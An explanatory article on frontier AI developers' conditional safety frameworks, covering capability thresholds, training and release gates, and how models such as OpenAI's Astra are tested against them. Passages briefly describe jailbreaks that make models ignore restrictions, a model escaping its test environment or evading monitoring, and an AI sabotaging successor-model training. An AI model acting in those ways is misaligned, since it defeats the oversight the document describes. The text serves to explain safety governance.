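# Conditional safety frameworks: capability thresholds set in advance to gate frontier AI releases

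## What a conditional safety framework is

A conditional safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer promises to adopt certain protections if a model has certain dangerous abilities. The developer makes this promise before it knows what its next models will be able to do. If a model turns out to have one of the listed abilities, the developer must have the protections in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training it any further. A developer that cannot put them in place must stop the release or the training they apply to.

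The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, and address severe harms such as biological attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes such frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but their effectiveness as uncertain.

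### Why a series of releases is hard to judge

An aircraft maker decides what an aircraft should do and then builds it, but a developer of language models has much less control over the result. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well on its training tasks. The developer can't tell from the plan for a training run whether the finished model will be able to break into a company's network, so it has to test the model to find out. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. After a few days of internal evaluations, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had cyber abilities at Critical, the top level in its framework.

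A model's abilities can also grow after training, since better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) may bring out something that earlier tests missed. Developers also increasingly update their models without fully retraining them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted, so the version that needs testing can keep changing.

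New models arrive weeks or months apart, but some of the evidence about them takes longer to gather. Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty when it introduced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but wrote that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

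A developer that judged every release from scratch would face this question several times a year, each time with incomplete evidence and a finished product waiting to go on sale. Writing conditions beforehand lets the developer settle part of the question while less is at stake. It also gives the developer's teams time to prepare. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and teams that know which model ability will require it can start early. Anthropic says its policy had this effect, because the need to meet its own standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

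A conditional safety framework combines elements of two broad ways of organizing engineering work, plan-driven and agile. The developer fixes its safety conditions ahead of time, as engineers using a plan-driven method fix requirements, tests and approvals before work starts. It then applies those conditions to products that it revises every few months, much as engineers using an agile method work in short cycles and revise the plan after each one.

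### The rule, and one example of it

Under a conditional safety framework, a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold must have a set of safeguards in place or stop. The threshold is a description, fixed in advance, of what a model can do or help someone do. Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, restricting access or protecting the weights. The developer may therefore go ahead if tests of the model show that it is below the threshold, or if tests of the safeguards show that they are in place.

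Some in the industry describe thresholds more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, treats a threshold in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as a sign that a model's risks warrant deeper inspection and, "in some cases", stronger safeguards. On that reading, a developer whose model crossed a threshold could inspect it more closely and then make no changes.

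Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through an example of the strict version. The example begins with a threat model, a specific account of who could use an AI model to cause severe harm and by what steps. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. A capable enough chatbot might stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, and so make that expertise available to anyone who wanted it.

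Karnofsky uses this to set the threshold, which he calls a "tripwire". He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep knowledge of the field. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

The developer then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, then count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run it, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. If it does badly, it is very probably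 below the threshold. If it does well, the developer doesn't learn much, because answering questions about biology is very different from guiding someone through a project.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. Without it, a model may score low only because the testers did not try hard enough. An indicative threshold is a test score, set in advance, that counts as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Developers can set this score low enough to leave a buffer, so that safeguards are required when the model is close to having the dangerous ability, rather than only once it clearly has it.

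Karnofsky's example requires two kinds of safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage alone isn't enough because users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Safeguards against misuse by users aren't enough either, because a thief with a copy of the weights can completely undo the refusal training, however well it resisted jailbreaks.

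If the tests put the model well below the threshold, the developer releases it and has nothing to do beyond the testing. If the model is at or near the threshold, the developer has to show that both safeguards hold. The fullest way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the developer cannot show that the safeguards hold, Karnofsky's rule forbids it to deploy the model or even to store it. He adds that the developer would probably have to pause further development as soon as warning signs appeared.

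### Gates on training, internal use and release

A gate is a point that a developer may not pass until it has met stated conditions. Developers can set gates on training, on use inside the company or on release to the public, so what stopping means depends on how far along the model is.

A gate on training mainly guards against theft, since someone can steal a dangerous model whether or not the developer sells access to it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes theft from misuse by customers. If a model could increase the risk from bioweapons, METR wanted the developer to have strong information security before building it, and monitoring and usage restrictions before deploying it. A company with excellent monitoring but poor security would therefore have to delay training more such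 models.

Training also carries risks now that developers let models run code and use tools while they learn. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also said its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that the safeguards worked. The company cited both the test results on Astra and a recent security incident, so it was not acting purely on a written rule.

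A conditional safety framework can also cover a company's internal use of a model. Between training and release, the company's staff work with the model, often for research and programming, and it may have access to systems that customers cannot reach. Under METR's proposal, a developer that could not reliably stop users from getting help with bioweapons would have to keep the model from its own employees as well. OpenAI's framework is less clear about internal use. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a high level of cyber ability "probably" obliges the company to guard against misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers did not intend, before it uses a model internally on a large scale.

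The most familiar gate is the one on public release, and how much it must restrict depends on the kind of release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can later add a filter or withdraw the model, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky therefore suggests that a developer might rule out publishing the weights of a model that reaches the threshold while still selling access to it with safeguards in place.

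*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels that OpenAI uses to decide when a model needs safeguards. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and must have safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm and must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

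### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023. The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the policy's most notable part was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic arranged those procedures in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of required safeguards modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

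A week later, METR argued that every policy should name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, the response if protections fell behind, and a way for outsiders to check. METR hoped to win over both people who thought AI was extremely dangerous and people who thought it was too early to worry, since the two groups could agree on what to do if a given ability appeared even if they disagreed about when it would. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

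The proposal contained an exception for competition. If rivals kept scaling dangerously and all other remedies had failed, a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling too, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Some developers later adopted a related provision, the marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has already raised the overall risk.

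OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which credited responsible scaling policies as a forerunner. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI's current High and Critical levels come from this scale.

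Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024, according to its page *Frontier safety*. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, the company traces a foreseeable path to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. Karnofsky pointed out that the first version did not specify which safeguards went with each level and left the company to choose them case by case.

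Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had secured together with South Korea (press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each was also to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary. The full text, reproduced in the document archive AGORA, lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. A company could therefore meet the commitments with a framework that contained no capability thresholds.

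Karnofsky's essay followed in September 2024 and spread the phrase "if-then commitments", which he credited to an earlier paper. He had helped METR develop the idea, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page, *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at Anthropic on the design of its policy. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's as version 3.4.

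### How many developers have one

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the newest full count, twelve developers with policies. A July 2026 research paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, still used that figure. Most of the growth came around the Seoul deadline. METR's 2024 edition recorded that only three of the sixteen signatories had detailed policies in August 2024, and its March 2025 edition already listed twelve developers.

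Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index by the nonprofit METR, lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

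The twelve documents differ in how much of the if-then rule they contain. They are sorted below by the elements METR found in each as of December 2025.

| Developers | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
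| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

By this count, nine developers had set capability thresholds, and six of these had also set conditions for halting both deployment and development. A "yes" means only that METR found some wording to that effect. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", while G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, states that it must pause further capabilities development if it cannot reach the required level of security.

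## How a capability threshold is written

To write a capability threshold, a developer has to turn a fear about future harm into a description that testers can check a model against. OpenAI has published most of its reasoning for this process. It first decides how large a harm must be for its framework to apply, then identifies which abilities could lead to a harm of that size, and finally specifies what a model would have to be able to do before the company must act.

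### From a harm to a sentence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week and cost $5 billion would not meet this definition unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people. OpenAI says it defines severe harm this narrowly so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It handles smaller harms through its other safety measures.

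Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures. It covers only the gravest harms, such as a threat to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves any numerical definitions in the law to separate compliance documents. OpenAI divides its documents in a similar way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, and notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

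Once it has fixed the size of the harm, OpenAI decides which abilities to track. It tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in a harm of the size defined above.
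- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example) would not allow the same people to cause the same harm at the same scale and cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so the list leaves out some grave dangers. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, for example, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It keeps them on a secondary list of research areas, which have no High or Critical level. The last criterion also leaves out harms that build up over years if people could still repair them. Anthropic has no such list in its policy, but it promises to set out its criteria for choosing threats in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

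For each area that passes, OpenAI writes a threat model. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who oversee the framework, reviews and approves each one. For biological weapons, the threat at the High level is a terrorist attack with a known kind of weapon by a group without state backing. As in Karnofsky's example, such a group mainly lacks expertise, so the threshold has to describe a model's ability to supply it.

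OpenAI defines its High threshold by who receives the help, how much help counts, what to compare it with and what the person can then do. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

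"Counterfactual" assistance means help beyond what the person would have had anyway, and OpenAI measures it against a 2021 baseline. Someone planning an attack today could turn to several companies' chatbots. If OpenAI counted those as part of what the person already had, each new model would seem to add little once a slightly weaker one was on the market, and the industry could reach a very dangerous level of capability without any single model crossing a threshold. Fixing the comparison in 2021 prevents this. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new kinds of weapons, comparing a model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

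Testers can't apply a written threshold directly. For its evaluations, OpenAI divides the development of a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and tests for sensitive information at each stage. It also sets indicative thresholds on its automated tests.

### The current wording

Developers revise these documents often, so any comparison needs dates. OpenAI's current version is from April 15, 2025, although OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would change the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's newest *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, is from April 17, 2026.

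OpenAI and Anthropic have the following thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The wording is condensed, but the vague terms are the companies' own.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
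| New biological and chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon with potential for catastrophic harm |
| Cyberattack, larger scale | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None |
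| Cyberattack, new kinds | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal | None |
| Help with AI research | High: has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | None |
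| Automated AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation |

For known weapons, the two companies' thresholds concern almost the same kind of user, but OpenAI's requires only that the model help create the weapon, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen but couldn't help spread it would be above OpenAI's threshold and arguably below Anthropic's.

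The companies diverge further on new weapons. OpenAI considers what an expert could do with the model, while Anthropic considers a capable team that lacks one kind of expert. According to Anthropic's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programs. The missing specialist would be one of perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to follow its threat model more closely. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by operating laboratory tools and completing the work alone, a route that Anthropic's framework lacks.

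The largest gap is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and Anthropic has none. At High, OpenAI worries that automation would greatly increase the number of ordinary attacks. At Critical, it worries more about attacks that defenders have never seen and cannot predict.

OpenAI also watches cyber ability because a model that could break out of its test environment or get around monitoring could make it harder for the company to track every other risk. A model at High in cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially this one, and notes that no other category triggers those safeguards. If OpenAI has set the cyber threshold too high, the safeguards against misalignment will also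 arrive late.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misalignment. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage. The sabotage must be of a kind that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, such as manipulating the training of successor models. Most of this description concerns how people use the system, so the same model could be above the threshold at a company that lets it run much of the company's research and below it at one that uses it to answer customer emails. Anthropic accordingly labels the column listing these thresholds "Capability or usage threshold".

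Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 of its framework then added a lower level, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these levels poses a significant risk but is still short of the CCL, and the company responds with assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk. Anthropic has considered something similar for automated research, writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible there.

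An early level of this kind gives a developer time to prepare and avoids treating a model as harmless until it becomes critical. It is also a weaker promise, because "in proportion" lets the company decide the response, whereas OpenAI's High level sets a standard for security and, for weapons and cyberattack, for protection against misuse.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), takes an "outcomes-led approach" and defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological risks, and in loss of control. Testers cannot observe these outcomes in a model, so they have to work out which abilities would be enough to cause them. A capability threshold would have settled that judgment beforehand. However, a threshold tied to an outcome still applies if a model finds a way to cause that outcome that nobody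 wrote down.

### Two ways to measure faster research

Automated AI research differs from the other areas because things can go wrong without anyone attacking anyone. The companies fear that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, new abilities could appear faster than people can test for them. Anthropic points out that all the other threats would then develop very quickly too. A threshold for this danger has to measure a rate of progress, which both companies have found awkward.

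Anthropic's threshold can be met in either of two ways. The simpler one is that its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what is competitive. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean double the previous rate. A footnote explains what doubling means, using an example in which developers' computing power grows 3× in a year and their algorithms also become 3× more efficient:

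- Baseline progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9×
- Double the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81×

Doubling the baseline rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. Because gains multiply from year to year, this requires an 81-fold increase in effective computing power, which is 9 times for the first year multiplied by 9 for the second. An 18-fold increase in a year, twice the baseline figure, would equal only about 1.3 years of baseline progress, since 9 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly 18.

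The 81× is harder to reach than it may appear, because automated researchers can improve algorithms but can't produce chips. If computing power kept growing at 3× a year, efficiency would have to improve by 27× in one year, which is three years of the usual gains (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns against confusing its measure with a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling that input does not necessarily double progress.

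To meet the threshold, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the increase. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified a hard case. Suppose a shortage of chips would have slowed progress from 9× to 3× a year, but AI tools kept it at 9×. The tools would then have doubled the pace of progress, since at 3× a year it takes two years to reach 9×. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall rate had not risen. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate may well remain steady. This choice is defensible, but a company could come to depend on AI for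 most of its progress without meeting this part of the threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it causes a "generational" improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is completing the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

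OpenAI's threshold is nominally a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's a twofold one. With the numbers from Anthropic's footnote, five times the baseline rate would be 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000× in a year. This conversion is rough because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic compares amounts of overall progress in AI capabilities, using effective computing power as an illustration. OpenAI counts the weeks between models, and a "generation" is not a fixed amount of progress, because the gap between two models depends on when a company decides it has enough to release and what it calls the result.

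The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, whereas Anthropic's baseline rests partly on its own expectation of how fast progress would have been. A developer that used automated researchers to produce a 2024-sized generation every 10 weeks would have doubled its 2024 rate. That might well put it over Anthropic's threshold, but it would still be far from OpenAI's, which requires a generation in one fifth of the 2024 time.

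The two measures also give different amounts of warning. Anthropic's threshold can be met by an acceleration that the company "observes or expects". OpenAI describes its one-fifth test as a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, a developer that waited three months to be sure would have passed through about three more generations. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", to catch the change earlier, but it does not define "superhuman".

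Frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic lists what it plans to do at its threshold and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

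Most of the wording above describes what a model can do. A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which is a maximum probability for a specified harm. It might promise not to release a model that adds more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. The Seoul commitments allow companies to use either kind of threshold.

A capability threshold already depends on a judgment about risk. METR defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require robust new mitigations. Supporters of risk thresholds want developers to state that judgment openly. They can point to nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all distinguish manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

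The main argument for risk thresholds is that ability is only one of several things that determine how much harm a model does. For attacks by users, a simple estimate is:

expected attacks per year = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

In an example with invented numbers, 20 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, the safeguards stop all but 1 in 100, and the model's help adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. That gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.02 expected extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A weaker model adds only 1 point but has no safeguards, because it fell below the capability threshold. That gives 20 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A risk threshold would require the developer to act on the weaker model, which is ten times as dangerous, but the capability threshold does not.

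It would also let a developer treat different kinds of release differently. A model poses less risk when a hundred vetted researchers can use it than when a billion people can, even though its capabilities are the same.

The argument for capability thresholds is that most of the numbers in the estimate are guesses. Testers can measure, with difficulty, how much a model helps a novice, and they can attack the safeguards and count how often they get through. But no test of a model can show how many people will try to build a weapon next year. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20, the estimate for the first model runs from 0.0002 to 0.02 expected attacks a year, and a limit of 0.001 falls within that range. The developer could then justify releasing the model by assuming 0.2 attempts a year, or withholding it by assuming 20.

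Insurers and airlines can check risk estimates against long records of accidents, but no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics. A developer that wants to release its model is also in a poor position to judge that risk impartially. Outsiders can more easily check a claim about what the model can do, because they can rerun the test. Such a claim also gives engineers a specific capability to prepare for.

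In practice the companies mix the two. OpenAI uses a capability threshold to decide when safeguards are needed, then judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic also promises to analyze in its Risk Reports how much absolute risk remains after its safeguards. Google DeepMind says it explicitly determines whether risks are acceptable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states what probability of disaster it would accept.

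This division of labor is sensible while nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Testers can measure ability, so it makes a better trigger than a risk estimate. But the companies still have to decide how much risk is too much. A risk threshold would make that decision explicit, whereas with this mixture they make it when they interpret words such as "sufficiently".

### What the words leave open

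OpenAI's High level for biological weapons depends on the word "meaningful", which could refer to a relative or an absolute change. In an ideal experiment, 5 of 100 novices might succeed with the tools of 2021 and 8 of 100 with the model. That is a 60 percent increase in the success rate, which sounds meaningful, but 92 of 100 novices still couldn't make the weapon, so someone could reasonably argue that the change is small. The word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has the same problem, since even a doubling of the success rate may be tiny in absolute terms.

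The word "many" has already mattered in a real decision. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met this threshold. The evidence included high scores on benchmarks, one of which OpenAI built internally from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

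These are few systems if one counts pieces of software, but could be very many if one counts computers, because a flaw in a widely used browser exposes every machine that runs it. OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. It also summarized the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the framework's "without human intervention", because it would still allow a person to choose the target and help along the way.

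In this case OpenAI read its own wording generously and put the model in the stricter category. Under the same wording, a company facing more pressure to release could have insisted on a dozen systems, or on proof of "all severity levels", and kept the model at High. OpenAI acknowledges that test results only inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Anthropic uses footnotes to try to clarify some of its terms with examples, including the few hundred specialists, the millions of dollars and the comparison with COVID-19. These help show what the company has in mind, but most follow "e.g." or "for example", so they don't bind it. It's unclear whether a model that could replace one of 2,000 specialists would count.

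More exact wording would also have drawbacks. In 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance, explaining that such tests might miss emerging risks or be triggered well before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A precise score written into a policy can therefore be out of date by the time a model reaches it, and developers can aim to stay just under it. A company that commits to a badly chosen score must either follow a rule it no longer believes in or change the rule just as a model reaches that score.

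Anthropic has struggled to make its threshold for automated research precise. The company defined it with a multiplier, a baseline, a minimum number of model generations and a condition about causes. It still revised how it applies the threshold in April 2026, and again in July after discussions raised further problems, including the case of steady progress described above. In its July changelog, the company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

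Vague wording is mainly a problem for outsiders, who cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise if they cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concedes that its flexible approach creates this difficulty, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It prefers to keep the wording flexible and have third parties, probably under government authority, decide whether each developer's argument is good enough.

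## How developers test whether a model has reached a threshold

Developers base their claims that a model is above or below a threshold mainly on test results. For example, OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists the tests, Astra's scores and many of the scores that OpenAI had chosen as warning signs.

### From automated tests to a finding

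OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release. It also tests AI agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a substantial advance. It tests existing models when it changes how people can use them, for instance by letting customers fine-tune them. A model first goes through automated tests that OpenAI can repeat for each release, and each test has an indicative threshold.

For biological weapons at the High level, OpenAI thinks a novice's main difficulty would be practical laboratory work, especially fixing experiments that go wrong and knowing things that experts rarely write down. It gave Astra four tests of this knowledge. The table's last column counts every refusal as correct.

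| Test | Content | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions on laboratory problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people in the field | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
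| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based these thresholds on the scores of human experts. It used the experts' consensus answers for the tacit knowledge test and roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores for the other three. The groups were small. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, and one more strong volunteer could have moved it.

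Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but its result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The two scores come from 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. That is still above the threshold.

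OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in this area as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. It tested for the Critical level by having Astra predict the results of laboratory experiments, and Astra fell short on all four current tests. Thresholds were harder to set here. For three of the tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls those thresholds preliminary.

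The company compiles its automated results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect their interpretation. Its Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive". Deep dives include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and tests by outside organizations.

Experts can notice when a model has succeeded against too easy a target, which an automated test might miss. In OpenAI's deep dive into Astra's cyber abilities, experts supervised Astra's attacks on real software but could not give it any knowledge or ideas, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version, which made it an easier target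 than the threshold describes. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

### Why OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound

A model may score low only because testers failed to draw out its full ability, so OpenAI tries to test a model the way a capable attacker would use it. Testers choose the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and organize its work. They also use a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, it would also fine-tune the model for the tests, because attackers could do the same.

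Even after this effort, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. Users may later find better prompts and scaffolds, or spend longer on a task than the testers did. If OpenAI had stopped the browser attack after a day, it would have recorded a failure. A version without refusals doesn't always do better. On one test of protein function with a threshold of 0.60, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained to be helpful regardless of danger scored 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

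Other developers promise less. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that seven of the twelve published policies included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and nine covered when or how often to test. The xAI and Magic policies were among those without this intention. This is a serious gap because METR also found that both relied heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. If a developer relies on benchmark scores without bringing out a model's full capabilities, it may not know that the model is well past a threshold.

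### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

A developer can act either when it finds that a model "has reached" a threshold or when it "cannot rule out" that the model has. Under the first standard, the developer treats the model as safe until there is evidence that it has the dangerous ability. Under the second, the developer applies safeguards until there is evidence that the model lacks the ability, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed without them.

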